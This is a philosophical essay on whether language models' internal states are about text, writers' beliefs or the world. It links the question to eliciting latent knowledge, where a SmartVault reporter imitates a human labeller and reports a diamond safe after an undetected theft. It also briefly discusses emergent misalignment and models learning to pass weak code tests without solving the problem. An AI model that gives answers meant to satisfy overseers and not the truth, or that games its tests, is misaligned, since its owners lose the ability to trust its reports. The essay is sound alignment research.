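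where d_ij is the number of months between the two, counting December and January as neighbours, and C is the same function for every pair. March and April, for instance, appear together about as often as September and October do, once we allow for how common each word is. Word embeddings compress a table of these relationships. Karkada and colleagues prove that if the table depends only on distance, the main components of the embeddings are sines and cosines of a word's position in the year. The months therefore form a circle. The same approach predicts a curve for historical years, from which a linear probe can read off the date. Large language models turn out to have much the same shapes inside them.

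The circle remained when the researchers removed every sentence in which two months appeared together. They attribute this to a *latent variable*, here the time of year, that also affects many other words. If words like "snow" and "harvest" tend to appear with certain months, a model can recover the months' order without any sentence that mentions two of them.

This result weakens the contrast between word statistics and the world. Karkada and colleagues trace the models' maps and calendars to word statistics, and those statistics to things outside the text, such as the seasons. It does not follow that the models represent those things. The seasons affect text only through what people write, and people writing in English often describe December as a month of snow, though it is summer in Sydney.

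*Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) draws a more confident conclusion from similar evidence. It found information about dates and places in the embeddings that language models produce for longer pieces of text. The signal remained after the paper tried to control for simple associations, for example by dating book titles with and without the author's name. The paper describes the signal as grounded information about the real world, though it calls the controls preliminary and allows that changes in grammar could explain the signal for time. Old-fashioned wording is good evidence of when someone wrote a title, so a state that responds to such wording could predict the date without being about time.

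Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a *world model*. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) defines one as an internal representation of how an environment behaves, which lets an agent simulate it, predict it and adjust to it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses a much broader definition, under which a world model is a broad network of concepts with relations that people can interpret. Even WordNet, a database of how the meanings of English words are related, can be one. Barenholtz's static embeddings might well meet Søgaard's definition, but they don't meet the first one because they can't simulate anything.

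### Why information does not settle content

Better probes would not settle whether a model represents text or the world, because one state can carry information about many things at once. On Dretske's definition, a state carries the information that something is so if, in the right background conditions, the state makes it certain. Other philosophers require only that the state make it more probable. Under either definition, smoke carries information about both the fire and the dry wood that fed it.

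With text, the overlap is unavoidable. Let W be the location of a city, T all the text a model has received, and S the model's internal state. For a model with only text to go on, W can affect S only through T. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, then gives

I(W; S) ≤ I(T; S),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The state can never carry more information about the city than it carries about the text. If a state represented whatever it carried most information about, a text-only model could never represent a city in preference to the text. But the same rule would confine human vision to patterns on the retina, since everything we see of a dog has to pass through them. The rule is too crude, and the amount of information is the wrong thing to look at.

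Millière and Buckner say that most theories of content also require the system to *use* the information. In their example, a model has to continue a sentence whose subject is singular or plural. A probe might show that the activations carry this information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers erase it and check whether the verbs stop agreeing with the subject.

The use condition excludes information that is present in a network but has no effect on its output. It doesn't determine whether the state for Reno is about the city, writers' beliefs or word statistics. If someone edits the state and the model's answer changes from "east of Los Angeles" to "west of Los Angeles", the model was using the state, but the answer would change in the same way in all three cases. Millière and Buckner add that neither condition explains what would make the state *wrong*, which is why many theories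 also consider what the system's history selected the state to do.

### Four replies

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world because they meet five conditions taken from the leading theories of representation. Under these conditions, a state should carry information, affect behaviour, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of its subject, and owe its role to a process of selection. As evidence that models mirror structure, they cite experiments in which GPT-3, an early text-only model, had to name the position of a single 1 in a grid of zeros. After seeing examples only for northerly and easterly directions, it could answer correctly for south and west, and it also succeeded when the researchers rotated the whole grid.

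They also reject the inference that a model trained only on text can represent only text. Cats cause people to write about cats, and that writing affects the model, so a causal chain connects cats to the model's states. A representation also doesn't have to be caused by what it represents. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, but a drop in air pressure causes both the reading and the storm. And representing the world may be the best way to predict text, as when a model has to continue a physics textbook.

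The case is strongest against the view that text-only models *cannot* represent the world. It is weaker at showing what a particular state represents, because states about word statistics could also carry information and affect behaviour, and Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that several different sets of things can share one structure. They also accept some negative results, such as the finding by Keyon Vafa and colleagues that models which perform well on navigation tasks can have incoherent internal maps. They think there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but they consider it an open question exactly what in the world the models represent.

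In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant reaches the opposite conclusion, starting from how scientific models and maps represent things. He argues that what a model represents depends on norms for its proper use, so a map of Lisbon represents Lisbon even if a tourist tries to navigate Brussels with it. When a language model continues "Venus is a" with "planet", he takes the output to represent the English word, not a kind of astronomical object. Many tokens are fragments such as "ired", from "undesired", which stand for parts of words but not parts of anything in the world. The models also learn from texts, and their makers call them models of *language*. He concludes that each model represents a class of appropriate linguistic productions, and that its makers decide what counts as appropriate. On his view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, and treating its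 answers as direct reports about the world is a misuse.

Ruyant may disagree with Goldstein and Levinstein less than he seems to. He asks what the whole model represents for the people who use it, and a model that represents appropriate texts for its users could still contain states about planets. His verdict on misuse also depends on current norms. He allows that established practice can create norms of use, and many people now ask chatbots for facts.

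Søgaard distinguishes *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from *referential semantics*, which concerns what the text refers to. Knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle takes only the inferential kind. He argues that language models also have the referential kind. Researchers can line up the word vectors for two languages without a dictionary and then extract a dictionary from the match, which he says would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to one another. Researchers have also found simple mappings from language models' vectors to those of image models and to recordings of brain activity.

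The translation argument doesn't clearly separate facts from beliefs. If English and German writers all mistakenly thought that Reno was east of Los Angeles, the two sets of vectors could match perfectly and both contain the mistake. The match with images is better evidence, because what a photograph shows doesn't depend on what writers believe. Søgaard claims empirical support only for *weak* referential semantics, meaning reference to things as some other representation presents them. Strong referential semantics would be reference to the world itself.

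He thinks reference can also come from outside the model, through the model's place in a chain of communication. Proper names are the clearest case. Someone who has only read about Reno can still have beliefs about Reno. Much of what people know about distant places and the past comes from such testimony, often as text. If text can connect a reader to Reno, perhaps it can connect a language model to Reno too.

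This reply rests on Kripke's account of names, in which a name refers through a chain of speakers leading back to the occasion when someone first gave it. Millière and Buckner explain that people can refer to something this way even if they know very little about it or are wrong about it. Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Some philosophers answer that a design that reproduces human usage serves the same purpose, and others drop the requirement. A person who reads that Reno is west of Los Angeles has also usually been to some city and travelled in some direction, while a text-only model has done neither. Finally, the account covers only what a model's *words* refer to, and the model's internal states might still be about something else.

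If the reply does extend to internal states, the state that places Reno east of Los Angeles is about the city, and it is wrong. The model would have learned the writers' mistake along with their subject. But a model can also predict a mistake while representing the facts correctly. Williams describes a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It might start from a correct representation of a country's capital and then shift its answer to the wrong city, because such a person would probably get it wrong.

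## Are these the same question?

A model that internally represents the correct capital but writes the wrong one, because the author it is imitating would get it wrong, behaves much like a human simulator. So the worry about models imitating text and the worry about reporters simulating humans may be the same worry in two settings.

The two questions are closely parallel. In the SmartVault, people's labels match the facts about the diamond wherever they can judge the case. Online, what people write matches the facts of geography for most cities. Both kinds of training reward agreement with what people produced, so a model can earn the reward by tracking either the facts or what people say about them. These strategies give different answers only where people are wrong. Reno is roughly the same kind of case for the language model as the undetectable theft is for the reporter.

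Burns, Ye and colleagues write in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that a model trained to imitate text may reproduce people's errors, and that a model trained to produce text people rate highly may make errors the raters can't detect. For both problems, they propose looking for the model's knowledge in its activations instead of its output. Christiano and colleagues' worry about whose beliefs a language model's words express also connects the two problems.

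Still, the text-or-world question is about the predictor's states, while the question about reporters is about how the system gets from those states to an answer.

### Four combinations

In Williams's imaginary Poland, the capital has moved from Warsaw to Kraków, but most people haven't heard about it. Suppose a predictor has been trained on a huge body of text, including a few ministry addresses and local newspapers that reflect the move. Someone attaches a separate reporter to it, trains the reporter on questions that people can answer, and then asks it for the capital of Poland.

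| | Reporter translates the predictor's states | Reporter simulates a person |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor's states are about the world | "Kraków" | "Warsaw" |
| Predictor's states are about text | "The likeliest next word is 'Warsaw'" | "Warsaw" |

If the predictor's states are about the world, one of them represents the Polish government as being in Kraków, which helps it predict the new addresses. A translator finds that state and puts it into English, while a simulator doesn't use it and answers as a labeller would.

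In the standard ELK problem, the predictor's states are about the world, but the reporter simulates what a person would say. Christiano and colleagues stipulate that the predictor models the theft, because otherwise it would have no latent knowledge to elicit. Even if someone proved that the predictor's states are about diamonds and robbers, the reporter could still be a simulator. Answering "the world" to the text-or-world question therefore does not reduce the worry about reporters.

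Now suppose the predictor's states are only about text. They represent that "Kraków" tends to appear in recent ministry addresses and that "Warsaw" tends to follow "The capital of Poland is". A faithful translator could report these facts about words, but not where the government sits. A reader might work that out from the addresses, but that would be the reader's own inference. Likewise, if the SmartVault's predictor had states only about pixels, a faithful translator could describe the coming footage in detail but report nothing about the diamond.

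Such a translator would also do badly in training. The labels for other countries are "Paris" and "Rome", so a reporter that answered with remarks about likely next words would be penalized every time. Training would push it to give only the city's name. Its answer would then read as a claim about Poland, although the states it translated were still about words.

Simulation is easier with a text-directed predictor, since a labeller's answer is just more text. The simulator answers "Warsaw" whether its predictor is text-directed or world-directed, but the two mistakes need different repairs. A better reporter could reveal the move to Kraków if the predictor represents it. If the predictor represents only words, the fault is in the predictor, and no reporter can translate a belief that the predictor doesn't have.

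The grid leaves out a possibility from the last section, that the predictor's states are about what writers believe. A translator would then say that most people think the capital is Warsaw, which is the simulator's answer with "most people think" added. The owner of such a predictor would gain very little by choosing the translator over the simulator. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that fine-tuning moves language models in roughly this direction.

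Christiano and colleagues' account of translation requires a predictor whose variables are about the world. They think of translation as two steps, from the predictor's variables to reality and from reality to the person's variables. They admit that they can't specify these mappings precisely or say why we should expect them to exist. One approach they are excited about starts from the hypothesis that the predictor and the person are reasoning about the same underlying reality, and that a given reporter correctly matches parts of the predictor's model to parts of the person's.

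To test the hypothesis, they would look for the reason a reporter's answers fit together as a person expects, then ask how much more probable that reason is if the hypothesis is true than it would be for a random reporter. If this ratio is large enough to outweigh the hypothesis's initial improbability, the reporter is probably a good one. A simulator's answers fit together because it searches for a story that a person would find coherent, so their coherence is weak evidence that the reporter is good. They acknowledge that the approach is vague. It also can't be applied to a predictor whose states are only about text, because the predictor and the person would then be modelling different things.

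### One model doing both jobs

A chatbot has no separate reporter, because one network both predicts and answers. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* considers an AI that learns to do a task, such as making money for its owner, while also learning to answer questions about the world. If it infers from executives' talks that a merger is coming and buys the stock, the owner wants to hear about both the talks and the merger. The AI's answers should draw on all the knowledge it uses for the task. The danger is that it will instead learn to predict how a person would answer, which is easier if the task already requires it to predict people.

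A language model is first trained only to predict what people write, so it has the machinery for predicting a labeller's answer before anyone asks it a question. Christiano and colleagues think a reporter trained together with the predictor will almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. They focus on reporters that model people independently, because a method that only prevented this reuse would not affect them.

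The two questions are closest when a pre-trained model completes a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is", because the completion is both its prediction and its answer. If the final state that produces "Warsaw" represents the next word in some person's text, it is already the state a simulator needs. It is hard to see how we could answer one question about that state without answering the other.

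The two questions can still have different answers earlier in the network. Williams's model of the bad geographer begins with states about the country and ends with states about what the author will write. *A problem and three ideas* points out that a model that predicts how a person will answer and a model that predicts the real answer share almost all of their computation. If so, someone could find that most of a network represents the world and still not know whether its final step predicts the real answer or a person's answer.

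Sturgeon, Africa and Black looked for a split of this kind in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026). They had the language model Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, among them Charles Darwin, and tested it on false claims that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. A linear probe, fitted to 800 true and 800 false statements, scored each claim on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1.

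After fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, the model identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but the scores of the period's false claims rose by only 0.05 on the scale. When the researchers challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), it defended those claims 14% of the time. They also tested *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning makes a model misbehave much more broadly than its training examples would suggest. Emergent misalignment raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28, and the model defended the claims put to it 56% of the time.

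The role-playing model seems to have world-directed states but give a simulated answer, since it talks about the aether while its internal estimate of the truth hardly moves. This reading assumes that the probe measures something about the world, and Sturgeon and colleagues allow that it may instead track a statement's coherence or how likely the statement is to appear. The claims of the period scored 0.43 after the fine-tuning, which implies about 0.38 before it, already well above the average falsehood. We would expect this if the score partly reflected how often people have asserted a claim. In that case, the experiment might have separated what people in general write from what one character would write, and both of those are about text. We can't place this result in the grid until we know whether the probe tracks text or the world.

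*My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* raises a similar doubt about Burns's proposed search. A model that is good at role-play can capture a wide range of human viewpoints, so the features that behave like truth inside it may include many belief systems besides its own. Burns expects few such features, which would make it practical to find them all and pick out the right one.

### Sentence, state and function

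People who ask what a reporter's answer "means" may be asking about the English sentence, the internal state that produced it, or the function the reporter computes from its inputs. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* offers notation that helps distinguish the three.

A person's model of the world contains a set of possible histories s, a probability P for each, and a rule O for what each history would look like on camera. The AI has its own histories s′, probabilities P′ and rule O′. A function called Answer takes a question q and a probability distribution over the person's histories, and returns a reply in English. Given some footage ω, the human simulator computes

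Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)),

which is the person's inference from the footage, put into words. The direct translator computes

Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))),

where c is a mapping from the AI's histories to the person's, applied to the result of the AI's own inference.

Suppose the camera shows a cat. In one of the AI's histories there is a real cat in the room, and in another someone has hacked the camera to show a video of a cat. The mapping c sends each history to its counterpart in the person's model. The simulator in effect uses a different mapping, which depends only on the footage. Since the footage is the same in both histories, this mapping sends both to the real-cat history in the person's model.

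Answer determines what the English sentence means, and it is the same in both formulas. "There is a cat in the room" therefore means the same thing whichever reporter prints it, and it is false when someone has hacked the camera. The two reporters differ in the function they compute, which is the whole formula.

The setup assumes that each of the AI's states s′ represents a history of the world, although no symbol stands for what the states represent. This assumption makes c the right mapping. The AI's hacked-camera history should map to the person's because both are about a hacked camera. If the AI's states were only about pixels, the two cat histories would have the same content, and there would be no correct way to map them to different histories.

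One of these things can change while the others stay the same. Suppose the vault's owner discovers that the reporter is a simulator, and changes the question on the screen from "Is the diamond in the room?" to "Would a viewer think the diamond is in the room?" The answer "Yes" now means something else in English, and in the undetectable theft it becomes true. The network's states and the function it computes have not changed, and the diamond is still gone. Retraining the reporter could change the function without changing English or the predictor's states, which is the aim of ELK. According to some theories of content, the states of two identical networks could be about different things because the networks had different histories.

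A correct mapping can also leave things out. If the AI's model includes bacteria but the person has no concept of them, c can report only that Alice is "sick". *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* tentatively concludes that this is probably not a fundamental danger, because events we can't understand are a problem only when they have consequences we can understand.

### Signs that a model knows

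For Christiano and colleagues, a counterexample counts against a training strategy only if the model gave a bad answer despite knowing better. Suppose a reporter answers "Yes" when the better answer was "No". The full list of their informal signs has seven items, which together strongly suggest that the model knew:

- The question is unambiguously about something out in the world, which they call Z. Here Z is whether the diamond is in the room.
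- The two answers are very different.
- Z has observable effects, and the person roughly understands them.
- The AI understands how the person uses the relevant words. It can predict what they would say about Z, even in hypothetical cases, and it would answer correctly wherever the person could judge Z correctly, if doing so lowered its loss.
- Z matters to the AI's original task, so that the best output depends on it.
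- Some feature of the AI's computation correlates robustly with Z, and this correlation causes the AI to have a lower loss.
- On this particular input, the same feature gives the AI a much lower loss than it would have had in a situation where "Yes" was the better answer.

Requiring the correlation to lower the loss excludes features that vary with the diamond by accident, and it resembles the teleosemantic condition on representation. But it doesn't separate distal content (the diamond) from proximal content (the footage). A feature that is useful because it tracks the diamond must also track something about the footage, just as a text-only model's state for a city must also track text. The list picks out the diamond because its first item is that the *question* is about the diamond, which determines what the sentence means but not what the feature represents.

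The last sign is awkward to apply to the case it should cover. Once the robber's fake screen is up, the camera will show a diamond whether or not the real one is still behind it. The predictor's forecast would have been just as accurate if the robber had put up the screen but left the diamond. Its accuracy does depend on the tampering, because with the diamond gone and no screen, a forecast of a diamond would have been badly wrong. So the test gives clear evidence that the predictor knows about the screen and weaker evidence that it knows about the theft. The result depends heavily on which alternative situation we compare with, and the list asks only for "some kind of counterfactual". This is acceptable for the owner, since a fake screen is reason enough to reject a plan.

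Consistency is another possible sign of a direct translator. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as holding a belief when its answers stay consistent across related questions, and larger models pass these checks more often. A good human simulator would also pass, because a well-informed person who hasn't heard the news would answer "Warsaw" however the question was worded, and the simulator would imitate that person.

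### Reporting beliefs and reporting the truth

Some researchers think the central problem in ELK is semantics, or what statements mean. Specifically, they mean the difference between a *first-person* and a *third-person* perspective. "The mug is on my left" is first-person because it describes what I will see if I turn my head, and it may be false for someone sitting opposite. "The mug is west of the keyboard" is third-person because people in different seats can all use it and check it against what they see.

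Training a predictor on its own observations requires only a first-person perspective. Two such predictors with different sensors would have no statements in common to compare. The reporter must then translate from the predictor's first-person perspective into the third-person language people share.

For a language model, the observations are tokens, so "the next word is probably 'Warsaw'" is a first-person statement and "the government sits in Kraków" is a third-person one. The text-or-world question is whether the model has any third-person content to translate. The question about reporters is whether that content reaches the answer. The form of the answer doesn't help settle this, because a simulator also talks about capitals and diamonds in the third person.

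Checking a translation is hard for a related reason. Someone checking whether a reporter has translated correctly can compare its answer only with their own beliefs about Poland, not with Poland itself. The check works when those beliefs are right, but in the undetectable theft they are wrong, so the correct translation looks like a mistake.

A translator is meant to be honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense, so it repeats the predictor's mistakes. If the predictor had no data on the new ministry addresses and represents Warsaw as the capital, the translator outputs "Warsaw". A reporter that did its own research and answered "Kraków" would be right about Poland but would misreport what the predictor represents. Building such a reporter would mean automating the discovery of facts, which is a different and probably much larger project than translation.

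When a plan scores well because the predictor foresees tampering, the predictor's beliefs already include what the vault's owner needs to know, so the owner doesn't need the truth from another source. If the predictor fails to foresee a theft, better sensors or more training might help, and a wrong answer about the theft is no evidence that the reporter is a simulator.

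## What does a reporter's training history say its answers mean?

According to teleosemantics, content depends on a history of selection, so two networks with identical weights but different training histories could have states about different things. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so kept animals alive, which is why pumping is a heart's *function*. Something can have a function it fails to perform. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any. Teleosemantic theories explain error similarly. A state is wrong when the world doesn't match what selection favoured it for tracking.

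*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for alignment researchers, describes a hypothetical network with an activation vector for horses that sometimes becomes active when it shouldn't. A record of the vector's activity wouldn't show that these activations are mistakes, but we can call them mistakes if training selected the vector for tracking horses.

### The frog and the pellet

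A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. This is usually a fly, but it could be a metal pellet. Either way, a signal passes from the frog's visual system to the mechanism that controls its tongue. When a pellet causes the signal, the signal is wrong if it means "fly" or "food", but correct if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the frog's history can't settle which of these it means. Suppose the flies around the frog's ancestors were all small, dark and moving, and nothing else was. Then snapping at flies helped the ancestors exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

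Even if the coincidence were less perfect, a problem would remain, because selection favours a trait for a whole chain of effects. The philosopher Karen Neander imagined antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that took up more oxygen, which let them reach higher ground with richer pasture, which made them healthier and more likely to reproduce. Each of these effects helped the trait to spread, so each could arguably count as its function. There is also the *distality problem*, which is that the frog's signal follows a pattern of light on the retina as reliably as it follows the fly.

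Ruth Millikan's solution is to ask what the signal's *consumer* needs. Here the consumer is the tongue mechanism, and the visual system is the *producer*. The signal means whatever had to be true for ancestral tongue mechanisms to do their job in the normal way. Their job was to feed the frog, which they could do only when food was there, so the signal means "food here, now" and is wrong about the pellet. This also deals with the distality problem, because the frog was nourished by the food and not by the light on its retina.

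Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, puts a similar view in general terms. Suppose a consumer whose biological purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a signal R with behaviour B. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures that B achieves E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain alarm call. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is near, so the call means "eagle". Papineau argues that it would still mean this if clouds and aeroplanes caused most of the calls. False alarms only waste effort, so the monkeys have the call because of the times when there really was an eagle.

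Neander instead takes a signal to mean whatever selection favoured its producer for responding to. A frog's visual system can't detect nutrients, so selection can't have favoured it for responding to them. Selection favoured it for responding to small, dark, moving things, so that is what its signal means. On this theory the frog is right about the pellet, but a brain-damaged frog that tries to catch its own leg is mistaken. To rule out the signal meaning light on the retina, Neander adds that selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the reverse.

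Dretske held that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. His example of magnetic bacteria showed that this definition may not settle whether a state represents a near cause or a distant one, so he also required that the creature be able to learn new ways to detect the same distant thing. If it can learn any number of them, there is no fixed list of nearer causes that its state could represent instead.

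Nicholas Shea's theory covers systems that produce some outcome across a range of inputs and conditions. Natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised this ability. An internal state's content comes from whatever information it carries, or structure it mirrors, that explains how the system produces that outcome.

### The diamond or the label

Evolution selects among many frogs, while gradient descent adjusts a single network. Most teleosemantic theories can allow for this difference, because on those theories learning within one animal's lifetime can also create functions. Training preserves whatever features of the reporter's computation lower the loss.

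The loss depends only on how well the answers match the labels. The diamond affects the loss indirectly, through the video and what the labeller thinks and writes down.

Suppose first that the labellers only watch the videos and never make a mistake. The diamond's presence and the label "Yes" then always occur together, like Fodor's flies and small, dark, moving things. Both help explain the reward. The diamond was on its pedestal, so the video looked reassuring, so the labeller wrote "Yes", so the answer "Yes" lowered the loss.

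To apply Millikan's or Papineau's theory, we have to decide who or what consumes the answers. One candidate is the vault's owner, who reads "Yes" and goes ahead with a plan. In Papineau's terms, R is the answer "Yes", B is going ahead, E is keeping the diamond, and C is the diamond's being in the room. The answer's content depends on what the owner does with it. So "Yes" means that the diamond is in the room, whether the reporter is a translator or a simulator, and that answer is false in the undetectable theft case.

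However, the training procedure, not the owner, used the answers during training, and an answer succeeded if it matched the label. A diamond in the room did not lower the loss directly, only through a label, just as light on a frog's retina does not itself feed the frog. If the training procedure is the consumer, "Yes" means something like "a viewer would say yes".

Neither the training procedure nor the owner fits Millikan's theory well as the consumer of the reporter's answers. The training procedure stops running before anyone relies on the reporter. The owner does rely on it, but Millikan also requires that selection or learning has shaped the producer and consumer to work together, and this hasn't yet happened with the reporter and its owner.

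The owner could provide some of the missing history by replacing any reporter that lets a diamond go missing. But the owner has no reason to replace a reporter after an undetected theft. A frog can't live on pellets that only look like flies, but a simulator can stay in use for years while the diamonds only seem to be safe.

Neander's theory is about perception, and it requires the thing represented to be a possible cause of the state that represents it. This makes the theory hard to apply to forecasts, because the diamond's location tomorrow can't cause anything today. It is easier to apply to a reporter that answers questions about footage already recorded. Selection can favour only sensitivities that a system has, so the theory may interpret the two reporters' answers differently. The translator's answers vary with the predictor's information about the diamond, while the simulator can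 be sensitive to the diamond only through the footage and the actions.

The simulator's training history suggests that its "Yes" means roughly that the footage would reassure a viewer, rather than that the diamond is in the vault. If the footage had been reassuring but the vault empty, the viewer would still have written "Yes", and training would have rewarded that answer. So responding to the diamond seems to have been useful only as a way of responding to whatever reassures viewers. Someone who thinks the "Yes" is about the diamond could object that no viewer was ever wrong during training, and that only what actually happened should count.

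The test gives a different result if the labellers open the vault and look inside. Training would then have rewarded "No" whenever the vault was empty, however good the footage looked. This favours the view that the reporter's answers are about the diamond.

Dretske's learning requirement helps less here than it does with light and retinas, because a system can learn any number of ways to detect human opinion, just as it can with the diamond. Engineers could put a pressure pad under the diamond, add a laser grid, and train the reporter to use both. Its answers would no longer represent any particular pattern of pixels. But a simulator could also use the new sensors to work out what a person would conclude from them, so open-ended learning doesn't show that the answers represent the diamond rather than opinions about it.

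On Shea's theory, the two reporters' states have different contents even if the reporters had the same training. The translator matches the labels because one of its states correlates with the diamond, which correlates with the label. The simulator matches them because one of its states correlates with what a viewer would conclude. But we need to know how each reporter works, as well as what training rewarded, to determine these contents.

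### When the labels are wrong

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 training videos fooled the viewers, so the labels match the viewers' opinions in all 1,000 cases but the diamond's actual location in only 950.

Papineau's point about false alarms supports treating the diamond as the content if the consumer is the owner, but not if it is the training procedure. Going ahead with a plan that loses the diamond doesn't help the owner, just as a monkey gains nothing by looking up at a cloud. But in training, a reporter lowers its loss as much by repeating a viewer's mistake as by repeating a correct judgement. The mistakes are then part of the reason training preserved the features that produced them.

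Faulty labels also break the tie on the other theories that had left a tie. For Neander, the history now contains real cases in which training rewarded a response to reassuring footage of an empty vault. By Dretske's strict standard, the simulator's "Yes" indicated only the viewer's agreement, because it didn't guarantee that the diamond was there. We could count it as indicating the diamond's presence too by making "no tampering" one of his background conditions, but that would rule out the cases that matter to the owner.

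Random errors have no such effect, because training can't favour a state for tracking errors that no reporter can predict. On Shea's theory, a faulty training set doesn't change the translator's content either. If training did produce a translator, its access to the diamond's location would still explain its 950 successes.

### Signs of knowledge as a theory of content

Christiano and colleagues list signs that a model knows something, and these come close to an information-based teleosemantic theory. A feature that correlates with a fact is like one of Dretske's indicators, and requiring the correlation to lower the loss is nearly the same as requiring that training selected the feature because it carries that information.

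The signs are stricter than a theory of content because they are meant to identify knowledge, which requires being right. One sign is that the feature lowers the loss on the particular input. A theory of content also has to cover errors, since a frog's signal can mean "food" even when a pellet causes it.

The signs also apply to the predictor, whose loss depends on the actual footage and not on anyone's opinion of it. The reporter's loss depends on labels, so if we applied a similar test to the reporter, a state that tracked the viewer's opinion would lower the loss at least as much as one that tracked the diamond. We could therefore have good evidence that the predictor represents the theft but no evidence that the reporter's answer is about the theft.

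### Can human feedback connect a model to the world?

Philosophers have had much the same argument about language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model trained only on text can have states that are about the world. Such a state must carry information about something in the world, and a selection process must have given it that function.

They think the information requirement is easy to meet because the people who write the text are in contact with the world. The function is harder to establish. A language model's *proximate* function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on the text. But a model might also have an *ultimate* function that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately.

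Their main argument is about the fine-tuning that follows a model's initial training on text. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods, and training makes the preferred answers more probable. The model's internal states that help produce true answers survive because they carry information about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function. The model can still make mistakes, because a state can fail to perform its function.

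They argue more tentatively that initial training on text might be enough in some domains. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. They cite Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as evidence. They expect this only in limited domains, since most text isn't governed by rules as strict as a board game's.

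*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that language models have trouble meeting the selection requirement. It therefore takes their states to be about word statistics before fine-tuning and, afterward, about the human beliefs that people express in text and in their ratings of answers.

The disagreement is largely about labels. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, the labels are perfect because the judges pick the answer that really is more truthful. Actual judges pick the answer they *believe* is more truthful, so when they are wrong, training rewards agreement with them rather than with the facts.

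*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) also objects that models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their text and feedback, and that people can easily distort those truths. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, contrasts language models with the frog, which goes hungry if it keeps snapping at shadows. On this view, a language model's selection history is connected to the world only through human raters.

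Williams offers a way to answer these critics. Human feedback tends to remove inappropriate outputs *because* they are inappropriate, so an answer's truth can help explain why training favoured it. This seems right for falsehoods that raters notice. The facts affect training through the rater's beliefs, much as flies affect the frog's tongue through its eyes. But when no rater notices that an answer is false, its falsehood doesn't affect training in this way.

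We would still need a reason to think the states represent the facts rather than the raters' beliefs about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't give one. They think traditional worries about exactly which content a state has are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable if we only want to know whether a model's states can be about anything besides text, but the vault's owner needs to know whether they are about the diamond or about people's beliefs about it.

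In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's contents may not correspond to human concepts at all, because models learn under unusual pressures. A reporter's state might then mean something with no good English translation, rather than "the diamond is in the room" or "a viewer would say so".

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can deal competently with the world without having states directed at it, at least where understanding is concerned. This is plausible wherever human beliefs are accurate, but they are not accurate in the case of the undetectable theft.

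*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues more sceptically that models learn to predict tokens throughout training, including fine-tuning, so any beliefs they have concern statistical relationships between tokens. This account of training fits fine-tuning on sample answers fairly well, but it is less accurate for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards whole answers and provides no correct next token.

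Some training doesn't rely on human judgement. For example, a model can learn to program by writing code that another program runs and tests, so its reward depends on what the code does. But faulty code can pass a weak test, so the model could still learn to satisfy the test instead of solving the problem.

### The meaning of the words

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers have been applying the wrong kind of theory. One of Grindrod's objections is that fine-tuning is relatively marginal. Models get most of their impressive abilities from initial training, so it would be odd if fine-tuning made the difference between having content and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that content and ability are separate, because simple organisms can have states with content. The objection is also weaker against the reporter, whose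 ability to answer questions comes from training on labels.

Grindrod proposes judging a model's outputs by theories of what gives words their meaning rather than theories of mental states. An ant that happens to trace "Nero played while Rome burned" in the sand hasn't meaningfully used the sentence. A language model's words differ from the ant's marks because they depend on an existing language.

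Grindrod uses two theories to show this. In Gareth Evans's account of names, some speakers know the person or thing a name refers to, and others can use the name by relying on those speakers. A language model can use names like the second group, although it can't help establish what the names refer to. In Millikan's theory of language, words have functions because of what earlier uses of them achieved for speakers and hearers.

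In the SmartVault case, this approach gives "Yes" its ordinary English meaning, whatever training selected the reporter's internal states to do. That meaning is the same for both reporters, so knowing it doesn't help the owner find out which one is answering.

### What the verdict would tell the owner

Whether the simulator's internal state is wrong during the undetectable theft depends on what that state represents. Either way, the screen shows "Yes" and the owner approves a plan that loses the diamond.

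The philosopher Paul Pietroski's story about imaginary creatures called the kimu separates content from behaviour in a similar way. The kimu acquire a mutation that gives them a brain state, B, in response to red. They enjoy B, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are fewer snorf here, because avoiding snorf is what made the response useful. On Neander's theory, B means that something is red.

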